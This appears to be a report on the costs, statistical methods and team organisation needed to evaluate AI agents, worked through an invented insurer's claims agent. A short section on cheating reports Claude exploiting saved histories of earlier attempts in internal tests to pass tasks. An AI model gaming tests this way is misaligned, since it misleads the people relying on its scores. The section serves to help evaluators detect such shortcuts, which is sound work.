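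Falling prices for AI have not made testing cheaper overall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance had dropped. Newer models are larger, which offsets the savings. Cottier's 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the fall in price for a given benchmark result at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. A developer has to pay the newest model's price to test it, but the insurer can wait until a cheaper model is good enough for its claims.

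Most of these figures cover little besides model fees. Grading can cost more than the attempt. On PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model fees, and grading it costs $66 with a cheap LLM judge or about $830 with a stronger one. Human graders cost even more. If a claims handler spent ten minutes reading each of the insurer's 36,000 trials, it would take 6,000 hours, or roughly three and a half years of one person's work. The insurer can therefore afford to have people read only a sample.

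Published costs can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's costs from its logs and found differences of up to 11.7 times. The largest arose because the original accounts apparently counted stored text twice, and others came from old price lists. A company will get a better estimate by running 50 randomly chosen tasks of its own and checking the invoice.

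### Ways to run fewer or shorter trials

Srinivasan and Menzies also tested successive halving, a form of staged testing with more rounds. In each round, the tester spends the same amount of money testing each remaining candidate, then drops the lower-scoring half. They replayed this method on stored results from 34 runs of coding agents over the same 48 tasks. Testing everything had cost $5,400. Successive halving reached their target after $354, or 6.55 percent of that.

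However, the target was lenient. At least 80 percent of the time, the method had to pick an affordable agent whose accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. With 48 tasks, no gap under 12.5 points is statistically distinguishable, so picking a noticeably worse agent could count as a success. Given a quarter of the full budget, the method found the best agent only 60.5 percent of the time, but its choices were on average just 1.4 points less accurate than the best. Staged testing therefore often misses the best agent but usually finds one close to it in accuracy, if one exists. The method also knew in advance what each task would cost, which a company running live tests does not.

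Companies can also save money by running fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a subset. The most accurate method overall sorted tasks by features such as subject, length and whether the text included an error message, then took one task from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 tasks instead of 500 cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result. Across 13 agents, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for randomly chosen tasks.

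The insurer has only 100 tasks per use case, so it has less to gain. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, running a fifth of them gave a median error of 4.1 points with sorting and 7.7 with random choice. On benchmarks of 45 to 50 tasks, random choice was off by about 10 points. On a set of programming-contest problems, sorting did worse than random choice, with a median error of 13.8 points against 4.2.

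A team that wants to find failures should choose the tasks that look hardest. When Asgari and colleagues had an LLM judge pick such tasks from SWE-bench, 53 percent exposed a failure, compared with 27 percent of randomly chosen tasks. The hard-looking tasks are a good starting point for error analysis, but they are a poor basis for a score because the resulting estimate was about 26 points off.

Ndzomga instead keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. This removed 44 to 70 percent of tasks and kept the agents in much the same order, but it did not reliably predict their scores on the full set. It would help the insurer choose between two agents, but not check whether either gets 98 percent of answers right. It also requires full results from at least 5 to 10 agents, and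 closer to 15 for stable rankings. Srinivasan and Menzies found that testing only on tasks of middling difficulty can make an agent look about 20 percent cheaper to run than it is, because this leaves out the hardest tasks, which cost the most.

Companies can also cut costs by repeating tests fewer times. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a rule from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In nine evaluations planned with about 200 questions and ten runs each, the rule would have removed 57 to 97 percent of trials and changed scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. These were question-answering and writing tests, so the savings may not carry over to tests of agents. A company that plans three runs of each task also has fewer repeats to remove than one that plans ten.

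Shi, Sun and colleagues shorten individual trials. Their software learns from the logs of other agents and stops a trial when it can predict the outcome, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. On three benchmarks, it cut the agents' steps by 13 to 26 percent, predicted the outcome correctly in 89 to 97 percent of the trials it stopped, and shifted scores by one to two points on average. But it needed thousands of logs from the same benchmark, and it cut fewer steps when those logs came from a different harness. The insurer won't have such logs for its own tasks at first, and cutting steps by a quarter would hardly justify collecting them.

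Agent tests are much harder to shrink than tests with short written answers. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the cost of short-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but they have cut the cost of agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

### The break-even volume

Model fees are much the same whoever runs the trials, so needing many trials is not in itself a reason to choose either an in-house team or an external provider. The choice depends more on fixed costs, such as salaries, tooling and the upkeep of test sets, which a company pays every year however much it tests. Spending on model fees, computer time and grading rises with each test.

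Kapoor and colleagues give some idea of the fixed work involved in testing. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. They built a system from scratch to run trials on hundreds of cloud machines, and had to make repairs when model suppliers changed their software. They also threw out an expensive set of results after finding that test data had leaked into one of the harnesses. They have since released their test runner for free and say it cuts benchmark setup time to hours. Companies can therefore avoid much of the tooling cost, but they still need people who can write test cases and notice when a result is wrong.

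Let F be the yearly fixed cost of an in-house team, v the in-house cost of each test, and p the price of the same test from an outside provider. For N tests a year, the company pays F + vN if it does the work itself and pN if it buys. The two are equal when F = (p − v)N, so the break-even volume is:

N = F / (p − v)

Above that number of tests, the in-house team is cheaper. If an outside provider's price per test is no higher than the in-house cost per test, the in-house team is never cheaper.

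In this invented example, one test means 100 tasks and three runs for one configuration in one use case. An in-house team costs $300,000 a year plus $1,000 per test in fees and grading, while a provider charges $5,000 per test. The in-house team breaks even at 300,000 / (5,000 − 1,000) = 75 tests a year. The insurer, which tests eight use cases monthly, needs 96 tests a year and would pay $396,000 in-house or $480,000 outside. A firm that tests one use case monthly needs 12 and would pay $312,000 in-house or $60,000 outside.

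The answer is sensitive to the price. If the provider charged $3,000, the break-even volume would double to 150 and buying would be cheaper for the insurer. But buying leaves some of the fixed cost in place, because someone at the insurer still has to decide what a good answer is, supply the cases and read the report. If that takes $100,000 of staff time a year either way, only the other $200,000 counts as F, and the break-even volume at the original price falls to 50.

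Frequent testing favours an in-house team, even when each test is small. An engineer adjusting an agent's instructions may want to test several versions in an afternoon, and paying an outside provider for each test would soon cost more than a salary. Model developers test even more often. Hugging Face cites the Pythia project, which released 2,464 saved versions of its models from different points in training. Evaluating every saved version of a small model can cost more than training it did. A developer is therefore likely to be far above the break-even volume for routine tests, but may be below it for a test that needs rare experts once or twice a year, such as one that checks whether a model can help with biological weapons.

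Good independent data for the formula are scarce. None of the cost studies above reports what it costs to employ an in-house evaluation team or what outside evaluators charge, so a company has to take F from its own payroll and p from quotes. Tool makers' published savings are weak evidence. For example, Future AGI's *AI Evaluation Platform ROI Analysis* gives the promised savings as $399,700 in one place and $394,700 in another, and it relies partly on a calculator for reporting software.

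### What a provider can spread over many clients

A provider can cost less than an in-house team if it pays once for something that many clients use. It uses the same test runner, cloud setup and statistical expertise for an insurer as for a bank. It also reuses general test sets, such as attempts to persuade an agent to break its rules. For example, Artificial Analysis reports results from the same nine evaluations for a long list of models in its *Comparison of Models*, so each additional model costs it little beyond the trials.

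A provider that has run the same tasks on dozens of agents can also use its past scores and logs to pick out informative tasks or stop trials early. The insurer doesn't have these records.

The provider has to pay other fixed costs again for each client. It has to learn the insurer's policies, collect cases from its complaints files, connect the agent to a copy of its claims system, and check an LLM judge against its claims handlers' judgments. It can't reuse much of this work for a bank, and confidentiality may prevent it from reusing the cases even for another insurer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider spends $600,000 a year on shared work and $40,000 on work specific to each client. With 30 clients, each must cover $60,000. With 60 clients, each must still cover $50,000, before the provider adds its selling costs and profit.

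Standard tests are therefore the most likely to be cheaper from an outside provider, and some may cost nothing because another organisation has already published the results. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics, auditors and journalists now pay separately for many of the same runs, because most publishers release only a total score without the individual answers. Companies in one industry could also save money by sharing tests. Several insurers could jointly pay for a set of cases about ordinary household claims, and each would then write only the cases that depend on its own policy wording.

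## What methods make an evaluation reliable?

Comparing the price of an in-house team with that of a provider assumes that both would do the work properly. Either one has to find out how the system fails, build tests that detect those failures, check the graders and work out how much of a score is due to chance. Even researchers often neglect the statistics. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16 percent of which reported any statistics.

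### Error analysis

Reliable evaluation starts with reading transcripts. A transcript is the complete record of one conversation or attempt at a task, including the messages, the tool calls and any documents the agent looked up. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe a procedure that they also teach in a course for engineers and product managers.

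At the insurer, the team would collect about 100 varied conversations. An experienced claims handler would read at least the first 30 and write a plain note on what went wrong for the customer. If the agent opened the wrong policy, then quoted the wrong excess and refused the claim, the handler would note the wrong policy, because it caused the other errors. The team would group similar notes into failure types and count them. An AI agent could then search the remaining conversations for more cases, and the handler would accept or reject each suggestion. The team would stop when new conversations no longer revealed new types or changed the old ones.

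The handler reads the first 30 without help because an AI agent's early guesses can bias a reader's judgement, as Husain and Shankar (2026) explain in *How many examples do I need for an eval?* The notes should also cover problems that aren't the model's fault, since customers suffer from those as well. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Handler's note | Failure type | Conversations out of 100 | What the insurer does |
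|---|---|---|---|
| "Quoted the excess from last year's policy" | Wrong policy version | 9 | Writes a code check that the agent opened the current policy |
| "Refused the claim, never said which clause" | Unexplained refusal | 7 | Builds an LLM judge |
| "She asked where her claim was and it couldn't look it up" | Missing feature | 6 | Has engineers add the tool |
| "Four paragraphs to say yes" | Too long | 11 | Changes the instructions, then looks again |

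Only two of the four types lead to a test. A code check may need only a handful of examples, including ones that should pass and ones that should fail for each condition. An LLM judge needs far more examples, plus regular maintenance, so it makes sense only for a failure that persists after the obvious fixes. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by Husain and Shankar, recommends pass-or-fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5, because reviewers disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4. A team that wants one overall number can report the share of conversations that pass every check.

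How the team picks conversations affects what it finds. It can choose them at random, take a few from each cluster of similar ones, or look specifically for complaints, very long exchanges and repeated retries. Only a random sample shows how common a failure is. But a random sample of 100 conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that affects 1 in 100 customers, so the team also needs some targeted searches. It should still include some random conversations in every batch, because targeted searches mostly find the kinds of problem people already had in mind.

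Before launch, the team has no real conversations to read. It can instead list the ways in which cases differ, such as the type of damage, the customer's mood and the state of the paperwork, and have a language model write a message for each combination. Asking a model for test questions without such a list tends to produce repetitive ones. Invented cases can't show how often a failure will happen, and *AI Evals* warns that they are unreliable for specialised documents such as legal filings. The same is probably true of policy wordings.

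Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests before reading any transcripts. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says it is a common mistake to write a scoring guide first. People revise their idea of a good answer as they read, and reviewers working through a checklist overlook whatever isn't on it. Anthropic's engineers recommend writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them, partly because two engineers can read the same specification differently. The insurer can do some of both. It knows before launch that the agent must never pay a claim without checking identity, so it can write that test then. But it will have to read transcripts to learn that customers send photographs one at a time and that the agent opens a new claim for each.

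The numbers in this procedure are rules of thumb from practice, and *AI Evals* describes its advice as "sharp opinions". Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 percent of development time in their projects. A company that plans a few days of testing at the end of a project is setting aside a much smaller share.

### Validity

A test is valid if it measures the quality that the company cares about. Anthropic's engineers give the example of Qodo, a company that makes code-review software. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model had improved mainly on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which an agent works through many steps, and these gave it a much clearer picture. More single-attempt tasks would only have given it a more precise answer to the wrong question.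 (Anthropic makes the model, so it had an interest in this explanation.)

Ready-made graders for qualities such as "helpfulness" or "coherence" often miss wrong decisions. An agent that politely and fluently refuses a valid claim may score well on both. Husain and Shankar would use such scores only to find transcripts worth reading.

A team has to combine the results of repeated runs in a way that suits how the agent will be used. If an agent passes a task 75 percent of the time, it has a 98 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts but only a 42 percent chance of passing all three. Anthropic's engineers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about pass@k, but an insurer needs pass^k because it has to treat identical claims alike.

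The insurer can check validity by giving a claims handler a mix of passed and failed conversations, without the scores, and asking which ones the company should be happy with. If the handler's answers don't match the scores, the test isn't measuring what the company cares about. After release, the team can also check whether complaints and reopened claims fall when the score rises.

### Checking an LLM judge against experts

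Experts have to agree with one another before a judge can be compared with them. Forum AI, an evaluation provider, measures that agreement and rewrites its definitions where agreement stays low. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.72 between two experts judging the neutrality of AI-written news answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Husain and Shankar prefer to let a single expert make the final decision, which is quicker. That suits a product team that needs a consistent standard, but outsiders may have less reason to trust one employee's judgment.

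Husain and Shankar recommend a separate judge for each failure type, with 100 to 200 expert-marked examples. Between 10 and 20 percent of these can go into the judge's instructions. The team uses another 40 to 45 percent to improve the instructions and saves the rest for one final check. Without that check, the team could adjust the judge until it matched the examples already used and still not know how well it would do on new ones.

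A single agreement figure can hide a useless judge. If 95 percent of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95 percent of the time. The team therefore needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. (*AI Evals* treats a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two, so it is worth checking which convention a tool follows.)

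Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. It passes 90 percent of the good answers and, by mistake, 20 percent of the bad ones. The pass rate it reports is therefore:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

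true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 78 percent of answers, the true rate is (0.78 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.58 / 0.7, or about 83 percent. With this judge, the raw score is too low when more than two-thirds of the answers are good and too high when fewer are. It also understates improvements, showing a real gain of 10 points as 7.

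The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If claims handlers mark 200 randomly chosen conversations and the judge grades those and 2,000 others, the corrected 83 percent is uncertain by about 7 points either way under Lee and colleagues' method. An estimate from the handlers' 200 marks alone would be uncertain by only about 5. Lee and colleagues found much the same with seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For every judge, a direct estimate from the human marks would have been more precise than the corrected one. On an easier benchmark, even a small model judged well enough to make the corrected estimate more precise.

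Arawjo recommends another way to use the same data, called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the handlers' pass rate on the 200 conversations and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample. If the judge passes 81 percent of the 200 but 78 percent of the other 2,000, the 200 were probably a little easy, so the method lowers the estimate by part of that gap. In the insurer's case, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points, as if the handlers had marked 320 conversations instead of 200. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, which the insurer's judge just meets at about 0.41, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

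Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of conversations. The simpler correction still works if the marked set contains an unusual share of bad answers, as it will if the team deliberately collected failures. But it assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates on the marked set and on the conversations it grades.

That assumption often fails when the company changes models. Suppose the insurer's new model is no better than the old one, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.8 to 0.6. If the team corrects the new score with the old figures, it rises from 83 to 88 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two small models answered biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one,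 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When both scores were corrected the same way, the comparison confidently ranked the wrong model first. The insurer should therefore have its handlers mark a new sample each time it changes the model.

An LLM judge can lead to false findings of a difference between systems even when it agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, these false findings were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For example, LLM judges tend to favour longer and more confident answers, so if one of two systems writes longer answers, the judge can give it a small advantage on task after task. A large test will make that advantage look statistically convincing.

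The wording of the judge's instructions and the choice of judge model also add uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors ignoring such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications. A team can roughly estimate this uncertainty by grading the same 100 conversations with two judge models and two or three versions of the instructions.

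### How much of a score is luck?

The standard error of a pass rate is roughly how far the rate would typically move if the team had drawn a different set of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that an agent either passes or fails:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For 400 tasks at 80 percent, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 76 to 84 percent. For 20 tasks at 50 percent, as in the insurer's rough first round, the standard error is 11 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

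The formula is unreliable when the pass rate is near 0 or 100 percent. If the agent passes all 100 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent could never fail. For small pass-or-fail tests, Arawjo recommends a standard alternative, the Wilson interval, which runs from 96 to 100 percent in this case. A perfect score on 100 tasks therefore would not show that the insurer's agent meets its 98 percent requirement. The agent would need to pass about 190 tasks with no failures for the interval to start at 98 percent.

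Evaluators should compare two systems on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise because neither system can benefit from getting easier ones. If an old agent passes 80 percent of 400 tasks and a new one passes 84 percent of a different 400, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 percentage points, so the 4-point gain could easily be luck. If both agents attempt the same 400 tasks, and the new one passes 33 that the old one failed and fails 17 that the old one passed, the gain is still 4 points but its standard error is only 1.8. The 95 percent interval then runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points.

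Repeated runs can make the comparison more precise still, because some outcomes change on a rerun even when nothing else does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant if the tester ignores the pairing, and 8 points if the tester compares them task by task. Averaging many runs of each task as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. The gains from averaging are limited, however. In an example of Miller's, a second run removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and four runs remove half, but no number of runs removes more than two-thirds, and reducing the rest requires new tasks.

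Some teams lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to get steadier results. Miller advises against this unless customers will get the same setting, because otherwise the team would be testing a different agent from the one customers use.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the insurer's 400 tasks are 40 past claims with ten variations of each, and the variations of a claim always pass or fail together, the team has only 40 independent results, and the standard error is 6.3 points instead of 2. Most real sets fall between these extremes. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a standard error three times as large once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. Similarly, three runs of the same 100 tasks don't give 300 independent results. The software library *evalci*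 (2026) handles both cases by treating each group of related results as one unit.

Comparing many configurations can also produce false differences. Fifteen configurations make 105 pairs, and if all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would still look different at the usual 5 percent threshold. A competent analyst adjusts for the number of comparisons or picks a winner and tests it again on new tasks.

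### Keeping a test set useful

A test set becomes less useful if its tasks and answers get into a model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. Public benchmarks are the most exposed to this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now testing models on data that they could not have seen before. The insurer can keep its own cases private, but its contract should bar the model supplier from training on them. Its engineers can also spoil the test by copying test cases into the agent's instructions or by tuning the agent to the same cases for months. A small set that nobody uses for tuning will show whether this has happened.

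An old test set may also no longer reflect the company's business. Forum AI, which publishes its standards but not its test questions, aims to keep 65 percent of its test set fixed to compare results over time, and replaces the rest as the subject changes. When the insurer replaces some of its tasks, it can run the old agent once on the new set. Otherwise, it won't know whether a lower score means a worse agent or harder tasks.

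A test is saturated when every serious candidate passes nearly all of it. It can no longer rank them, but it can still reveal that something has broken. Anthropic's engineers move such tasks into a regression set, which they run continually to catch old failures that return. *AI Evals* suggests running tests that always pass less often or retiring them, starting with those that use expensive LLM judges. The insurer should also consider what a failure would cost. A code check that the agent never pays more than its limit is worth keeping even if it hasn't failed in two years, because it costs almost nothing to run.

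Each result needs a record of the exact configuration, the version of the test set, the graders and the date. The record should also include the judge's model and instructions, since a supplier's update to the judge can change the score even when the agent stays the same. If the team keeps the individual answers as well as the totals, it can later compare a new agent with the old one task by task.

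After changing the model or harness, the team reruns its tests and then reads new transcripts, because its stored tests cover only the failures it already knows about. *AI Evals* suggests reading at least 100 new transcripts after any significant change, and 10 to 20 a week in between. Many companies apparently lack this routine. Anthropic said in the announcement for its 2026 online event, *Evals for AI Agents*, that most teams with agents in use can't tell whether a new model improves their product.

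### Reading transcripts for cheating and broken tasks

Sound statistics can't make a score reliable if the tasks are broken. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95 percent. The new harness may account for some of the rise. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to look for mistakes that hurt its own model, and a team that investigates only disappointing scores will mostly find mistakes that lowered them.

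METR found several tasks in its own benchmark that told the agent to reach a certain score, while the grader required it to beat that score. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed, while those that ignored the target did better.

A task that no agent passes is more likely to be broken than hard. Anthropic's engineers suggest writing a reference solution for every task and checking that the graders accept it. They also warn about faults in the test environment. If the computer runs out of memory, a whole batch of tasks may fail together, making the agent look worse than it is.

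To find cheating, the team has to read successful attempts too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the saved history of earlier attempts at the same task. The insurer could easily make a similar mistake if it builds test cases from old claims and forgets to delete the original handler's decision, which the agent can then look up. If 1 in 20 passes involves a shortcut like this, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen passes has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one. The team should then close the loophole and rerun every configuration, since other configurations may have used it too.

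### Questions for a team or a supplier

A manager doesn't need to know the formulas to find out whether a team or a supplier can do this work. These questions should be enough:

- Can you show me some transcripts you read last month, and the failure types you found in them? A list of general qualities such as "helpfulness" is a bad sign.
- What could go wrong for our customers that this test would miss?
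- What share of good answers does your judge pass, and what share of bad answers does it fail? Who marked the examples, and have you checked again since the last change of model?
- How small a difference could this test detect? Did both systems attempt the same tasks?
- How many of the tasks are variations of the same case?
- Who has seen the test set, and what has changed in it since the last result?
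- When did you last find a broken task or an agent that cheated? "Never" probably means that nobody has looked.

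## How must a company be organised to run evaluations and act on them?

Companies often fail to act on what their testing teams find, and then even a skilled team makes little difference. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people about testing products built on language models, and 17 of them struggled to turn results into improvements. One interviewee had asked whether the company would withdraw its product over bad scores and got no answer.

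### What companies do now

The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked at companies ranging from tiny start-ups to the Fortune 500, mostly on products that used another company's model, so the study is evidence about companies that deploy models rather than companies that develop them.

It sorts their work into ten practices. Four are ways of testing: informal first checks (which 12 of the 19 described), user feedback (17), experts' judgement (15) and automated tests (13). Three concern test design, such as turning "useful" into something a person can look for. The last three are organisational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are measuring, writing methods down, and lobbying for time and money.

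The informal checks, or "vibe checks", consist of trying things out and seeing whether the answers feel right. They can be quite orderly. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for many fictional characters, judged whether the answers sounded like a real person, and scored each out of ten in a spreadsheet. Automated testing was less developed. Only three interviewees used LLM judges, and none ran a large benchmark suite on a finished product.

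Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a common way to collect user feedback, but several interviewees doubted their value. One who worked on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible errors the user found. Watching people use the product was more informative. At one maker of voice systems for cars, engineers saw the assistant do something only roughly related to the request and called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

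Teams at Microsoft also relied on people reading outputs in an earlier study by Nahar and colleagues, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. According to van der Maden and colleagues' summary, teams spent 76.6 percent of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms. Van der Maden and colleagues think manual testing may be a lasting part of the job, because people notice things that no metric covers. Earlier researchers tended to see it as a burden, or as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

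Later figures partly support both views. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, found that 59.8 percent of organisations that evaluated their agents used human review and 53.3 percent used LLM judges. This sample and the earlier one are too different to show a trend, but automated grading can evidently become common without replacing human review.

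Many companies do much less. In the same survey, 52.4 percent of respondents ran offline evaluations, 37.3 percent ran online ones, and 29.5 percent did no evaluation at all. Among those whose agents were already in use, 22.8 percent still did none. Yet 89 percent had software that records what their agents do, so a good number of companies have the transcripts they need for error analysis but don't test. LangChain sells evaluation software, 63 percent of its respondents worked in technology, and about half were at firms with fewer than 100 people, so the figures may well overstate how much companies in other industries evaluate their agents.

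Companies seem to do most of their testing in-house. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,837 people, of whom only 95 had agents in live use. Most of those 95 checked accuracy with methods they had built themselves, and fewer used third-party tools. Under a third were satisfied with this part of their technology. Cleanlab had a commercial interest in finding dissatisfaction, because it sells products that address it.

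In-house tests also miss failures. According to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises surveyed in June had released an agent or feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. About 17 percent had no dedicated evaluation tools, and the same share relied mainly on the model makers' tools. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, another account of the survey, notes that the respondents were self-selected. Even a random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

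The figure of one half is weaker evidence about the quality of testing than it seems. A company with fifty AI features and one failure counts the same as a company whose only agent failed, and a company that monitors its agents closely will notice more failures than one that doesn't. Respondents also didn't report how many failures their tests had caught.

VentureBeat's later surveys are hard to read as a trend. In August, 61 percent reported such a failure, but that figure covers only companies that test before release (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that the share of organisations with full trust in automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, while the failure rate hardly moved. Companies rarely change their minds that fast, so much of the rise is probably due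 to a different set of volunteers answering the survey.

### From a result to a repair

Seventeen of the people Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble acting on evaluation results, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". Sometimes the result was too vague. A young woman who tried one team's training chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the tone, persona, answer length or order of the conversation. In other cases the result was precise but the cause was unclear, because a low score could come from any part of the system or from a combination of parts.

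The study also uses this name for a problem that has little to do with diagnosis. The interviewee who asked about withdrawing the product had a score for "groundedness", which measured how closely the answers stuck to the customer's documents. The engineers' only plan for a bad score was to watch for trends. Better diagnosis wouldn't have helped, because management had never decided what to do about a bad score.

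For the diagnostic problem, the study recommends three habits that it draws from the more successful teams and from related work. One is to design the tests along with the product. An interviewee did this with system theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. At the insurer, it would go roughly like this:

1. The team names an outcome it must prevent, such as paying a claim to an impostor.
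2. It works out how the agent could cause it, for example by starting a payment before confirming who the customer is.
3. It turns that into a requirement: no payment without a completed identity check.
4. It writes at least one test for the requirement and records which test belongs to which requirement.

When a test fails, the team knows which requirement the agent broke and where to start looking for the cause, which they can't learn from an overall quality score.

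Another habit is to keep a shared log of what people notice and to meet for half an hour a week to update the tests. Experts should explain why an answer is wrong as well as marking it wrong. Teams should change one thing at a time, measure the effect, and record both, along with the date and whether they kept the change. One interviewee's team often threw everything out and started again because it couldn't isolate a fault.

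Changing one thing at a time has drawbacks that the study doesn't discuss. Each change needs its own test, and a small test can't detect a small improvement. Testing changes separately can also miss faults that two parts cause together. Replacing one part with a known correct version is often quicker. If the insurer's agent misstates a customer's excess, an engineer can paste the right policy into the conversation and ask again. If the agent now answers correctly, the fault is probably in the document search. If it is still wrong, the fault is probably in the instructions or the model.

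The evidence for these habits is limited. One team told the researchers that keeping its evaluation records had saved it weeks, but nobody measured whether teams with these habits build better products. Interviewees were also describing their own work, and people who agree to talk about evaluation are probably more enthusiastic about it than most. Still, the habits take little effort, and a team will soon see whether they help.

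### Experts, owners and a shared team

A company needs regular access to people who know the right answer, and their time is the hardest resource to get. The interviewees found specialists expensive to recruit, and internal testers thought the work boring. The insurer's claims handlers will put off reading transcripts unless their manager gives them fewer claims to settle.

At the reading rates in *AI Evals*, with eight use cases and ten minutes per transcript, reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week for each use case takes 13 to 27 hours a week in total. Reading 100 for each after a change of model takes about 133 hours, more than three weeks of one person's work. If eight teams split this work, each spends a little over two days on it, and someone who understands the repair invoices can read them.

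Each set of tests also needs an owner who keeps the tests current, makes sure the reading gets done, and takes each serious failure to someone who can fix it. Many companies haven't settled who owns even AI governance as a whole. *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) describes a VentureBeat survey from early 2026 in which 43 percent said a central team owned AI governance and 23 percent could not agree on who owned it. Governance covers much more than testing, so the share with no clear owner for evaluations could be higher or lower.

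The insurer could put all its evaluators in one central team. They would build one test runner, use the same definitions everywhere, and share the statistical and grading skills that few product teams have. They would also depend less on the managers whose products they test. But they would know little about burst pipes or builders' invoices. Eight product teams would also have to queue for their help, and an engineer halfway through adjusting an agent will not wait more than a week for it.

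If each product team does its own testing instead, the evaluators sit next to the experts and results come back within hours. But the insurer then pays for eight test runners, and each team may define "correct" differently. People can disagree about definitions even within one product. At one company, an interviewee called a meeting to settle terms and discovered that the designers and product managers were talking about users' experience, while the AI engineers were talking about something else. They agreed to measure groundedness, mainly because it was the idea people rejected least.

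Neither the interviews nor the surveys compare the two arrangements, so the choice rests on reasoning more than evidence. For a company with several AI products, the best arrangement is probably a small shared team plus one evaluator in each product team, perhaps part-time. The shared team maintains the test runner and test environments, checks the LLM judges and helps with statistics. The evaluators in the product teams collect cases, read transcripts and decide with the experts what a good answer is. Platform Engineering's *The Agent Reliability Score* also makes the shared team responsible for ensuring, across all products, that the information agents act on is valid and that their actions are safe.

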